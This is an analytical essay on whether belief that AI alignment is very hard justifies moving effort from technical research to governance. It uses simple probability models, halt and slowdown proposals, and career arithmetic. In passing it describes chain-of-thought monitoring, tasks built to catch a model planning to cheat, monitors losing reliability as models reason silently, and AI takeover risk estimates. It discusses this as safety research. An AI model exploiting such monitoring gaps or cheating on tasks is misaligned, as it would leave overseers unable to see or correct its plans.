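# Does Believing AI Alignment Is Very Hard Mean Shifting Effort to Governance?

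## The question and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. AI governance covers the laws, agreements, institutions and company commitments that determine how AI is built, and the policy work and campaigning behind them. Both fields try to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, and they compete for some of the same people and money. Some people in these fields think researchers probably won't solve alignment before the solution is needed, and conclude that effort should move from technical research to governance. The best-known case is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that worked for years on the theory of alignment before turning to policy. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says the expected outcome is human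 extinction if researchers build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with anything like current methods. It also says a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this.

The move from pessimism to policy feels natural. It can still be a mistake, even for someone whose pessimism is entirely justified.

### What the two kinds of work look like

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given. Value alignment is whether it holds to general principles when its instructions conflict or when it meets a situation unlike anything in its training. Pachocki considers value alignment the long-term problem, and thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

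One technical job is monitoring the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. OpenAI uses monitors to read this reasoning and tries not to reward or penalise it in training, so that a model has no direct incentive to keep a bad plan out of it. An engineer might set a task with an easy way to cheat, check whether the monitor catches the model planning to use it, and work out what went wrong if it doesn't. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on the method less and less, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything down.

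A lawyer working on governance might draft a clause that obliges developers to test each frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) for dangerous capabilities before release. She has to define which models count, who runs the tests and what happens when a model fails, and then get a legislator's staff to read the clause. In June 2026 Anthropic released a legislative proposal on frontier testing alongside an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

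Governance can also aim at a halt, an enforced and usually international stop to building more capable frontier AI. The campaign group PauseAI wants this. A slowdown limits the pace of development without stopping it. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei called for slower gains in capability, though he said progress would still seem fast, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needs to "pace the frontier". In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, went further and proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. This is still a slowdown, because the researchers don't think people can stave off superintelligence for good (Axios, *First look*, 2026). More than 1,200 lab employees signed a weaker statement that July, asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI if that ever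 becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). Someone can sign that without wanting anything slowed today, so support for "pacing" is poor evidence of support for a halt.

### The inference and its missing premise

Seth Herd, in *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, gives the reasoning in its shortest form: if alignment is very hard, humanity must shut development down or probably die, and if it is less hard, people should mainly work on alignment. Written out as steps, the case for moving to governance is:

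1. Researchers are unlikely to solve alignment in time, that is, before someone builds AI that would be dangerous without it.
2. People who want to reduce the risk should put their effort where it does the most good.
3. Governance is the main alternative to technical work.
4. So effort should move from technical work to governance.

The conclusion doesn't follow yet. Even if one route will probably fail (step 1) and another exists (step 3), the other might be just as bad or worse. The argument also needs the premise that an extra unit of effort, such as a year of a capable person's work or a million dollars, raises the odds of a good outcome more in governance than in technical work. Tractability is the usual word for how much a given amount of extra effort raises the chance of success.

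Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the chance of solving alignment in time is 5%, and one more research team would raise it to 5.2%. Suppose also that the chance of a lasting halt is 2%, and an advocacy group costing the same would raise it to 2.1%. Someone with these beliefs is very pessimistic about alignment but should still fund the research team. If the two increments were swapped, they should fund the advocacy group instead, even though they would be just as pessimistic about alignment.

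Dickens (2025) is one of the few people to state the premise outright, in *AI Safety Landscape & Strategic Gaps*, a survey of the field that the think tank Rethink Priorities commissioned. Dickens thinks technical research and policy are both unlikely to prevent extinction, but is more optimistic about policy. One of his reasons is that people understand alignment well enough to see they are nowhere close to solving it, whereas it is less clear what good regulation would take. This argument has some merit, since good regulation might turn out to be easy, but it is a weak basis for comparing the two. His other main reason is that policy is more neglected. The survey's summary puts funding for getting safety measures adopted at under 10% of funding for research, based on quick estimates, and Dickens says he made no serious attempt to measure the split between research and policy. *The current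 bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) gives a ratio of about 3.6 researchers to every advocate in US AI safety.

The next person to work on a neglected problem is often more useful, because the easy work hasn't been done yet. But a problem can also be neglected because people tried to solve it and made no progress.

*Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, addressed to effective altruists (a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do most good), gives different reasons for the premise. It argues that much alignment research also makes AI more capable, that outsiders can't access the most advanced models, and that a company may ignore a safeguard that slows it down. These are serious points, and they would apply just as well if alignment were fairly easy, so a good part of the case for governance doesn't depend on alignment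 being hard.

### Hard, late, and not worth more effort

People in these debates tend to conflate three claims, any of which can be true without the others. "Alignment is hard" is about the total amount of work. "Researchers won't solve it in time" is about whether they can finish that work before dangerous AI arrives, given the pace of research. "More alignment work adds little" is about what the next piece of effort would change.

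A problem can be enormously difficult and still be solved on schedule, as when NASA met its deadline for the Apollo programme. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, discusses a scale by Chris Olah that compares the difficulty of alignment to that of building the steam engine, the Apollo programme, or settling P versus NP, an open question in theoretical computer science. Hubinger thinks it remains quite possible that alignment is as hard as Apollo, and is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP.

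In *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, Dickens argues that even an easier alignment problem could be solved too late. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, but the first steam vehicle followed only in 1769. It had no brakes, and its builder, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, allegedly drove it into a wall. Dickens argues that developers might not survive a similar mistake with superintelligence to correct it. One reader objected that a problem is hard if it has to be solved on the first try, which seems fair. The objection doesn't apply to Dickens's other scenario, in which a company knows how to align its system but rushes ahead without taking the time to do it because it fears a competitor. A rule that made the company wait would help in that case, while more research would hardly help.

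"Not in time" is also easily confused with "more work adds little". *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, a post from before ChatGPT that its author no longer endorses, assumes that the world spends $100 million a year on alignment and that progress grows with the square root of spending. Raising spending twentyfold, to $2 billion, would then speed up progress by √20, or about 4.5 times, so five years of research would accomplish what would otherwise take 22. If alignment needs 20 more years at the old pace and dangerous AI is five years away, researchers will fail at current spending but would succeed with the extra money. Both assumptions are guesses, and the author warns that the square-root rule would break down if the field ran short of talented people. Still, the example shows that a gloomy forecast at today's level of effort doesn't make further effort useless.

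People close to alignment research mostly accept that the problem is unsolved but disagree about how fast the field is progressing. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become more aligned as they became more capable, but not fast enough to match the rising stakes. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable. But he told Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because today's models aren't really superhuman.

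### How hard is "very hard"?

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) turned Olah's sketch into a more detailed scale. Each level corresponds to the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society radically.

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, without bad goals; good behaviour comes by default |
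| 2 | Human feedback: people rate a model's behaviour and training reinforces what they prefer |
| 3 | Constitutional AI: feedback from AI systems covers cases that human raters miss |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: AI helps people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI systems themselves help to improve through research |
| 6 | Oversight that also inspects a model's internal workings for signs of deception |
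| 7 | Experiments on contained but potentially catastrophic systems |
| 8 | Theory worked out in advance, because dangerous behaviour appears too suddenly for safe experiments |
| 9 | A new kind of AI to replace deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing; alignment is impossible in principle |

Martin suspects the levels are unevenly spaced, with big jumps between 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8. In 2023 he placed the methods then in use between levels 2 and 3. In Pachocki's account of OpenAI's training in September 2026, AI graders usually score behaviour against a written specification. That still sounds roughly like level 3, with monitoring of reasoning added.

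"Very hard" usually means level 7 and up, though level 10 is a different sort of claim. How hard alignment is also depends on what the aligned AI has to do. One standard requires a technique that keeps working however intelligent the system becomes. A laxer one requires only AI that is safe and capable enough to reduce the remaining danger, for instance by doing alignment research itself. Two people can agree on every technical fact and still give different levels because they apply different standards.

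Hardly anyone is certain of a single difficulty level, either. *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, the follow-up article, represents people's views as probability distributions. Many advocates of a pause put most of their probability on the hard end, where intermediate techniques may not scale and better human feedback may do harm by hiding problems. Some researchers' distributions have two peaks, one at each end. The article also provides the best link from "hard" to "more work adds little", which is that the effort needed to make a given amount of progress, and to check that the progress is real, rises faster at higher levels. The link is loose, though, as a reader pointed out that AI could take over much of the research and flatten that curve, and the reply conceded that the curve assumed no such help.

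Martin's advice includes governance at every level of difficulty and technical work even at the hardest. If alignment is easy, he wants more resources for misuse, economic disruption and geopolitics, much of which is governance. If it is moderately hard, he wants a harder push on alignment, plus governance to give the leading projects time to use the results. If it is very hard, he wants rigorous testing and interpretability work (the study of what goes on inside a model) to demonstrate the danger and build the motivation to stop.

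### Advice for whom?

*Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* opens by setting aside its readers' advantage in technical work, so its claim is that the field as a whole has too many people in alignment and too few in governance. That claim may be right and still be poor advice for a particular reader. A gifted interpretability researcher who dislikes meetings could do more good by staying in technical work while the field shifts toward governance, because her choice depends on her comparative advantage, or what she does best relative to her other options. Dickens concentrated on policy partly because others knew more than he did about neglected research ideas, although he had no background in policy either.

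Unlike a single person, an organisation can run several programmes at once and decide in advance what would make it change course. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) set out such a plan in public. The company expected its safety research to matter most in intermediate scenarios. In pessimistic ones, its role would be to gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent disaster and to "sound the alarm". In a near-pessimistic case, it might direct effort to safety research while AI progress halted. Anthropic acknowledges that the worst scenarios may look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. A company that waits for clear evidence before changing course could therefore wait too long, and Anthropic also makes its money by building the models.

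A field can divide its people between alignment and governance. This is roughly Herd's compromise, which is to work hard on alignment and slow progress as much as possible to give that work more time. The right division depends on how many people already work on each, because marginal value (what the next person adds) can differ a great deal from the average. Moving to governance may therefore be good advice for the next ten people who hear it but bad advice for the next thousand.

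### What evidence could settle it

Tests of current models, reports of incidents and forecasts of when dangerous AI will arrive bear on step 1. Step 2 is closer to a value judgement, though facts about skills and openings decide how it applies to a given person or organisation. Step 3 depends on whether governance can succeed without a technical solution, and whether countries could verify that their rivals were complying with a halt. The unstated premise needs the widest range of evidence: how earlier attempts to restrict technologies fared, what efforts to slow AI have achieved since 2023, how voters and officials respond to warnings, and what happened when pessimists changed jobs, including what alignment research lost when they left.

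## Models: whether governance replaces a technical solution or depends on one

People who agree that alignment research will probably fail may still want different things from governance. Some want a permanent ban on building dangerous AI, so that nobody needs a technical solution. Others want laws requiring companies to use a solution once researchers find one, or a delay that gives researchers more time to find it. Pessimism about alignment makes a permanent ban somewhat more valuable and those requirements much less valuable. Its effect on the value of a delay depends on how long the delay lasts and what sort of problem alignment is.

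In the formulas below, a is the chance that researchers solve alignment in time, and g is the chance that governance succeeds. The formulas give the value of one more percentage point of a or g, but not how much work it takes to gain that point.

### If either would be enough

*The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, a 2022 forum post, lists four approaches with a small chance of preventing disaster. They include solving alignment and reaching an international agreement to build many narrow AI systems instead of one general system. Some of the approaches hardly overlap, according to the post. It also raises the question of how sure people must be that alignment will fail, 99% or 99.99%, before they should recommend something else.

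Suppose there are two routes, alignment and a lasting ban, and each succeeds or fails independently of the other. Things go badly only if both fail, so the chance of a good outcome is

P = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − g).

An extra point of g helps only if alignment fails, so it adds 1 − a points to P. For someone who puts a at 50%, that is half a point. If they lower a to 5%, it is 0.95 of a point, so a tenfold drop in a less than doubles the value of governance. That value can't rise much further, because a point of g never adds more than one point to P.

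Governance therefore does not suddenly become the better choice at some level of pessimism about alignment. Going from 99% to 99.99% sure that alignment will fail raises the value of a point of g from 0.99 to 0.9999, an increase of about 1%.

By the same reasoning, a one-percentage-point increase in a is worth 1 − g. If a and g are both 5%, a point of either is worth 0.95, so the formula gives no reason to prefer one. With the numbers from the earlier example, 5% for alignment and 2% for a lasting halt, a point of alignment is worth slightly more than a point of the halt (0.98 against 0.95).

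Pessimism does remove a reason for favouring technical work, though. With a at 50% and g at 5%, adding a percentage point to a was worth almost twice as much as adding one to g. If a falls to 5%, the two are worth the same.

The formula assumes that the two routes succeed independently, which overstates the total chance of success. Careful companies and competent governments would help with both routes, so the two may tend to succeed in the same futures. If they succeeded in exactly the same ones, a and g of 5% would give a total of 5%, whereas the formula gives 9.75%. One commenter on the 2022 post also pointed out that progress on either route makes the other easier or buys it time, so they aren't really separate.

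The governance that fits this model is a permanent ban, or at least one that lasts as long as anyone might want to build the technology. Some campaigners ask governments for a permanent ban on general-purpose AI models, arguing that no experiment could show that such a system will stay safe forever.

### If success needs both

Plans that can succeed through any one of several measures are more robust than plans that need everything to go right. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* makes this point about the safety plan Google published in April 2025, which by the post's count depends on at least eight conditions. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, there would be a 43% chance that all eight held.

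Governance and alignment can depend on each other in this way too. Biosafety is a familiar case. A rule that scientists may handle the deadliest viruses only in maximum-containment laboratories is useful because somebody worked out how to build those laboratories, and the laboratories protect nobody if scientists are free to work elsewhere. A law requiring AI developers to use a proven alignment method is just as empty until a method exists. If g is now the chance that governments get every relevant developer to use one, then

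P = a × g.

In this model, a percentage point of governance is worth a, the chance that alignment succeeds. When a falls from 50% to 5%, the value of that point falls from 0.50 to 0.05, so pessimism about alignment is a reason to move away from at least this kind of governance. A point of alignment is worth g, the chance of good rules. Someone who puts g at 50% and a at 5% should therefore value a point of alignment ten times as highly as a point of governance.

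How much governance is needed alongside a technical solution depends largely on how much time and money the solution adds to building a system. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of draft research notes, considers a company that has learned to align its systems while rivals are close behind. If the method adds little time or expense, the company can share it and rivals will probably use it without a law, so good rules are nearly redundant. If the method makes a system much slower or more expensive to build, rivals who are racing hard will skip it, and their systems will probably go rogue. The company then has to outrun them indefinitely, sabotage them, or get governments to make everyone use the method, which makes good rules close to essential.

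Many people hold a mixture of these views. A commenter on the 2022 post divided the ways to survive into never building AI with general, human-like abilities and building it safely. Building it safely then needs both a technical solution and developers who use it. Keep g for the chance of a lasting ban, and write r for the chance that rules get developers to adopt a solution. The chance of a good outcome becomes

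P = g + (1 − g) × a × r.

If g is 2%, r is 50% and a is 50%, a one-point increase in g (the ban) is worth 0.75 and a one-point increase in r (compliance with safety rules) is worth 0.49, so the ban is worth about 1.5 times as much. If a is only 5%, the values are 0.975 and 0.049, and the ban is worth about 20 times as much. A one-point increase in a (alignment) is worth 0.49 in both cases.

This suggests that losing faith in alignment gives people a much clearer reason to change the work they do within governance than to move into it. A lawyer who drafts testing requirements and comes to believe that there will be no safe model to approve should probably ask whether those requirements can help bring about a halt. If they can only make developers follow good practice, then by her own reasoning they have lost most of their value.

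### If governance buys time

Governance can also postpone the date by which alignment must be solved, without changing the problem itself. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Axios that delaying superintelligence gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems it brings.

Suppose researchers have the same small chance, h, of solving alignment in each year. The chance that they still have no solution after T years is exp(−hT), meaning the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power −hT. So

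P = 1 − exp(−hT).

If h is 1%, the chance of success is 4.9% over five years and 13.9% over fifteen. A ten-year delay therefore adds nine percentage points, far more than most individual projects could.

On this model, however, people who are moderately worried about alignment have more reason to support a ten-year delay than the most pessimistic do. If h is 0.1%, the delay raises the chance of success from 0.5% to 1.5%. If h is 11%, the chance rises from 42% to 81%, which is close to the largest gain the delay can produce. An optimist who puts h at 50% also gains little, because five years would probably have been enough.

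A ten-year pause would also be politically difficult. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A US-China agreement that nobody enforced elsewhere would likely last a couple of years before the next developer reached the frontier. With h at 1%, six months add about half a percentage point to the chance of success, and two years add about two percentage points.

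The formula treats a solution like a lucky idea, which could come next year or in fifty years. Alignment might instead require several stages of work that have to be completed in order. The last column of this table assumes five such stages, each with a 10% chance of completion in any year, so each takes ten years on average.

| Years available | Chance of success: one idea, 1% a year | Chance of success: five steps in sequence |
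|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.02% |
| 15 | 13.9% | 1.9% |
| 30 | 26% | 18% |
| 50 | 39% | 56% |
| 100 | 63% | 97% |

These numbers are invented, but other choices would produce the same difference in shape. If the work has to happen in sequence, extending five years by six months adds about a hundredth of a percentage point to the chance of success. Even ten more years add less than two points, but a fifty-year halt makes success more likely than not. Somebody who sees alignment this way can dismiss the labs' calls for "pacing" and still think, without contradiction, that a long halt is the best hope.

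Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that would halt dangerous advances until people can develop superintelligence safely, which they say might take decades. Under this draft, which comes from the best-known organisation of pessimists, governance would therefore serve to gain time for a technical solution, not to replace one.

### Greenblatt's plans

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, ties political will directly to the time available for safety work in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He describes what people could do at different levels of political will, and measures the time as lead time, which is how long the leading developers can spend on safety before someone less careful overtakes them.

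| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Major powers, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with little support | No lead to spend; the team has limited computing power |
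| E | Almost nobody | Almost no dedicated effort |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Governance and technical work are complements here, because more political will gives researchers more time to do safety research. Ten years without that research would not bring the risk down to 7%.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a more detailed Plan A. According to Rodriguez and Cox, its authors give something like the plan a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Multiplying the chance that the plan happens by the 85% chance of then avoiding catastrophe gives about a 4–17% chance of both.

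Greenblatt recommends that effort go mainly towards Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most, even though risk differs tenfold between the best plan and the worst. Raising political will is the priority in Plan E. This can make sense because people can reduce risk either by moving the world to a better plan or by doing better within the plan it gets. On his figures, shifting one percentage point of probability from E to A lowers total risk by 0.68 percentage points. To take invented but not outlandish numbers for comparison, if some other plan has a 40% chance of happening, technical work that cuts the risk within it by two percentage points lowers total risk by 0.8 points, slightly more than the shift from E to A.

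A lead of a few months is valuable only if research is unusually fast during that time. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* explains how that might work in Plan C. The company keeps improving its AI systems until they are capable enough to take over safety research. Then it stops improving their general abilities and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy and get useful research out of them. The later it stops, the more the systems can contribute. In the buying-time formula, if they raised h from 1% to 20% a year, six months would do as much good as ten years at today's pace.

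Even so, the roadmap says misaligned AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C. It also says companies will probably do something less sensible in practice.

People who want a controlled slowdown and people who want a complete halt probably disagree most about whether AI can speed up alignment research in this way. Thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes MIRI's Nate Soares, who thinks people working with AI systems on alignment are likely to converge on wrong answers. If Soares is right, the extra research doesn't raise h and may do harm by making people confident enough to continue, so a long halt looks better than a well-timed short one. If he is wrong, a halt that freezes AI below the level where it could help would make every year of research less productive.

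### Can a halt last for ever?

A halt to AI development can replace a technical solution only if it is permanent. The AI Futures Project considers a full shutdown, which it calls Plan S, a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. It recommends Plan A partly because it expects a shutdown agreement to break down eventually. The race would then resume, and people would still need an alignment method.

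If a halt has a constant 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century. At 5% a year, it has less than a 1% chance. A halt will eventually collapse if its yearly risk stays constant, however small that risk is, so it can be permanent only if the risk keeps falling.

There are reasons to expect it to rise. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, a little below what some near-frontier models of 2025 needed. But researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation, so a model trained at the limit would be more capable each year. The agreement therefore restricts research as well as chips, and research is easier to hide. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors imagined a secret project in 2040 that had made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient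 during the halt. In this scenario, the project is a few years from automating AI research while the official talks on how to restart safely drag on.

In response, a commenter in the same discussion proposed dismantling the industry that makes advanced chips. The United States, China and their allies would destroy many existing chips, the factories, and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. They would also disperse the teams who know how to build them. The commenter estimated that if the agreement later collapsed, rebuilding the industry and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years, during which governments could revive the agreement. Most secretly kept chips would wear out after about five years.

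China's experience gives this some support. Another commenter cited reports that a Chinese team including former engineers from ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced lithography machines, had completed a prototype in 2025. It had not yet produced working chips, which the government aimed to achieve by 2028. The commenter estimated that China had been trying since about 2019. So rebuilding could well take around a decade, even for a large state that can hire experienced engineers. The *AI 2040* author who replied thought the proposal might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that 100,000 hidden chips would give their owner a much bigger advantage in a world where nobody else had any.

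Dismantling would also address the fear that a failed agreement could leave the world worse off than no agreement. Under a slowdown such as Plan A, countries keep building data centres and robots. If the deal then breaks down, they can race to superintelligence with far more hardware than they would have had without it. thezvi links this "dry tinder" worry to Tom Davidson. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a version in which extinction risk would have been only 10% without the deal, because shortages of computing power would have kept progress gradual. The post replies that speed may not be a major cause of the risk, and that what people know about aligning AI may matter more. That seems right if researchers use the slowdown to make progress on alignment, but the objection stands if they make little.

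Some supporters of a long halt think it needs to last only until the world is wiser. The commenter who proposed dismantling the chip industry imagined the United States and China being as friendly in 2126 as France and Germany are now, and would trust such governments to restart AI development slowly. Others would use the time to make people more intelligent, for instance through genetic engineering, and leave alignment to them. One wrote that humanity might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. The *AI 2040* author replied that raising the whole population's intelligence by three standard deviations was almost impossible within 30 years and still very unlikely within 60. A much smaller group of exceptionally able people could exist sooner, but the author doubted that they would necessarily be cautious, since many people racing to build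 superintelligence are already very clever.

All of these proposals still require a technical solution, but they postpone the need for it or hand the problem to people better placed to solve it. If a halt has a yearly chance d of collapsing and researchers have a yearly chance h of solving alignment, the chance that the solution comes first is h / (h + d). When d is 5% and h is 1%, that is about one in six. When both are 1%, the odds are even. If nobody does the research, h is zero and the halt produces no solution however long it lasts.

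A pessimist can accept all this and still argue for politics first and research later. In the example with five steps in sequence, five extra years of research before a fifty-year halt would raise the chance of finishing by the end of the halt from 56% to 64%. If the halt has a 2% chance of happening, that adds less than 0.2 percentage points overall. Raising the chance of the halt to 3% adds more than half a point. For someone with these beliefs, moving effort to governance now makes sense even though the halt would be temporary, provided that the effort can plausibly raise the chance of a halt by that much and that enough people remain, or can be trained, to do the research once the halt begins.

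## Models: what one more person adds to each side

The formulas so far give the value of one more percentage point of success on each route. Someone choosing a job also needs to know how much a year of their work would raise the chance of success, which is usually a tiny fraction of a point. They can't work this out just from knowing that the chance of success is low, as the earlier example of the research team and the advocacy group showed.

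### Odds and percentage points

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thought in 2022 that humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment. In a post announcing a "Death with Dignity" strategy, he proposed judging projects by how much they raise the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. On this scale, every doubling of the odds counts the same, whether it raises the chance of survival from 1% to about 2% or from 50% to about 67%.

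A reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts this goal but objects that talk of dignity is demotivating. The scale itself may help morale by giving a pessimist something to make progress on. But the first doubling adds about one percentage point and the second adds 17. A research team that could double the odds in either situation would do 17 times as much good starting from 50%, so in this respect pessimism lowers the value of one more team.

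Optimism also lowers what one more person adds to alignment, because doubling the odds of success from 98% only raises the chance to 99%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work when current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, now puts the chance of AI-caused extinction at 5–8% even if alignment makes no further progress. By his estimate, all future alignment research could lower that chance by at most eight percentage points.

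The comparison between the two routes depends on how much more pessimistic someone is about one than the other. If alignment has a 1% chance of success and a lasting halt has a 20% chance, doubling the odds of each adds about 13 percentage points to the halt's chance and about one to alignment's. But many people who are pessimistic about alignment think a lasting halt is unlikely as well. The calculation also doesn't show how much a year of work would raise the odds on either route.

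### Problems of unknown difficulty

*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, which Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote for the Global Priorities Project in 2014, offers a way to estimate this from almost no information. It deals with problems such as fusion power, where nobody knows even roughly how much work remains. In the model, people solve a problem once their total effort reaches its difficulty, D. Since D is unknown, Cotton-Barratt uses a log-uniform prior, which spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude: D is as likely to be 1 to 10 times the effort so far as 10 to 100 times.

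Let x be the effort so far and b the greatest difficulty the problem could have. The chance that people solve it by doubling x is

ln 2 / ln(b/x),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The top of the fraction is the width of one doubling on a logarithmic scale, and the bottom is the width of the whole range. If b is 1,000 times x, the chance is 10%. If b is a million times x, it is 5%. So making the worst case a thousand times worse only halves the value of the next doubling.

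Past effort matters much more than how much effort the worst case would take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers have put 3,000 person-years into alignment, and that solving it could take up to 1,000 times as much. One more person-year then has about a 1 in 21,000 chance of solving it. Suppose also that advocates have put 500 person-years into a halt, which could take up to a million times as much. One more person-year of advocacy then has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of achieving it. That chance is three times as high, even though a halt could take far more work than alignment, because less effort has gone into it so far.

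The model can reasonably be used for both sides, since Cotton-Barratt includes lobbying among the activities it may fit. Under the model, neglect is a better reason for moving to governance than the difficulty of alignment. But past effort on a halt is hard to measure, because decades of arms-control diplomacy may or may not count, and whether they do could change x severalfold.

Some kinds of pessimism still weaken the case for adding a researcher, even in the logarithmic model. Cotton-Barratt multiplies the model's result by the chance that the problem is soluble at all, and warns that the model fails for problems nobody could solve soon, like sending people to other stars. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* adds the case where nobody has a plan of attack. It quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said Bell Labs never worked on teleportation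 because "we do not have an attack". A commenter there compared this to MIRI's view that it saw no promising angle on the core of alignment. If that view is right, the next researcher may have nothing useful to do, which is a much stronger reason to leave than thinking the problem might take a million times more work.

It is hard to know whether a field has run out of approaches, though. Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) models someone who divides effort among ideas of unknown quality. When an idea fails, the person can't tell whether the idea was bad or the problem is hard. The best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and going back to abandoned ones. So a researcher whose favourite programme has failed should probably be slow to conclude that other people's programmes will fail too.

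A deadline changes the calculation again, because the value of an extra person-year then depends on the field's total effort by the deadline. If that total is four times today's, the person-year adds only a quarter of what today's total would suggest. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, therefore prefers early work, other things being equal, and work on risks that might come early. More people will probably join the field later, so a researcher working today makes the most difference if the danger arrives before they do.

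### The 2022 case for buying time

An extra year may be most useful late, when the field is largest, even if an extra worker is most useful early. Thomas Larsen, Akash Wasil and Olivia Jimenez included this point in their argument in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (November 2022). They expected AI with general, human-like abilities within about 5 to 15 years, and thought current alignment methods were unlikely to work. A few months earlier they had been urging technical people to attack the core of the problem, but they now recommended that 40–60% of alignment researchers work on delaying dangerous AI, up from the 20% they thought were doing so.

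They gave four reasons. A year's delay gives every alignment researcher another year to work. A year gained just before the deadline is especially valuable, since researchers will know more about the systems they have to align and may have AI assistants. Many people are better suited to buying time than to alignment research. Buying time also has side benefits, such as more trust between labs and more willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

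Much of what they proposed was still technical, so a researcher could follow it without going into politics. They wanted people to demonstrate failures in real systems, build tests that could persuade a lab to stop, and explain the risks to lab staff. They admitted to knowing less about governments. Mau, a commenter, thought this was a serious gap because the US government's size and reach made it worth considering.

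The argument about suitability relies on differences in talent. Larsen and colleagues found it plausible that the best alignment researchers are more than 50–100 times as valuable as the median one. If a median researcher gains the field an extra week, the best researchers get that week too, and what they do with it could be worth far more than anything she would have discovered herself. People with a reasonable chance of being among the best should stay in research. Larsen and colleagues write that 6 to 12 months of trying often shows who these people are, but also that it is extremely hard to predict which of the top 10% of junior researchers will turn out to be exceptional.

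### How much delay is enough?

Commenters on the copy that Akash Wasil posted to the Effective Altruism Forum worked out how much delay would justify the switch. Suppose N equally productive researchers have T years left, so that together they will do N × T person-years of research. If one of them switches to buying time, the field loses T person-years. If she delays dangerous AI by m years, the others gain about N × m. Switching therefore increases the total if

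m > T/N.

With five years left and 600 researchers (an illustrative figure), she has to delay dangerous AI by about three days in total, or about 15 hours for each year she works.

Emrik, a commenter who set out the argument in this form, called its underlying point probably the most important thing he had read on the forum, but he later became much less optimistic about it. In a footnote, Larsen and colleagues estimated that each hour a researcher spent this way would gain 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours of research. For one person working five years in a field of 600 researchers, that gain is equivalent to roughly 5 to 15 days of delay.

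The rule applies to one person at a time. If everyone switched, nobody would be left to use the extra years. Suppose a fraction s of the field switches and each person who does so causes the same delay. The total research is then proportional to

(1 − s)(1 + sk),

where k is the number of research hours that an hour of buying time would gain if everyone else stayed in research. The best value of s is (k − 1)/2k, which is always less than a half. For k between 1.5 and 5, it is between 17% and 40%. By this arithmetic, 40–60% is too many.

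Larsen and colleagues could reply that their estimate was conservative and left out differences in talent. Suppose 30 of the 600 researchers are each worth 75 median ones. The field then has the output of 2,820 median researchers, and a median researcher needs to cause only about 16 hours of delay over five years to justify leaving. One of the top 30 would need to cause about 49 days. More than half of the researchers could leave while most of the research ability stayed, provided that the most productive researchers stayed.

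### Where the difficulty of alignment drops out

The break-even rule does not depend on how hard alignment is. A harder problem makes each extra person-year of research less likely to solve it, but this applies equally to the research she would have done and to the research her colleagues can do in the time she gains. In Cotton-Barratt's model, difficulty divides both by the same logarithm. Two people with the same skills and the same estimate of N should therefore make the same choice, even if they disagree about how hard alignment is.

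Anyone who wants to buy time because alignment is hard therefore has to justify it with something the rule leaves out. There are several candidates.

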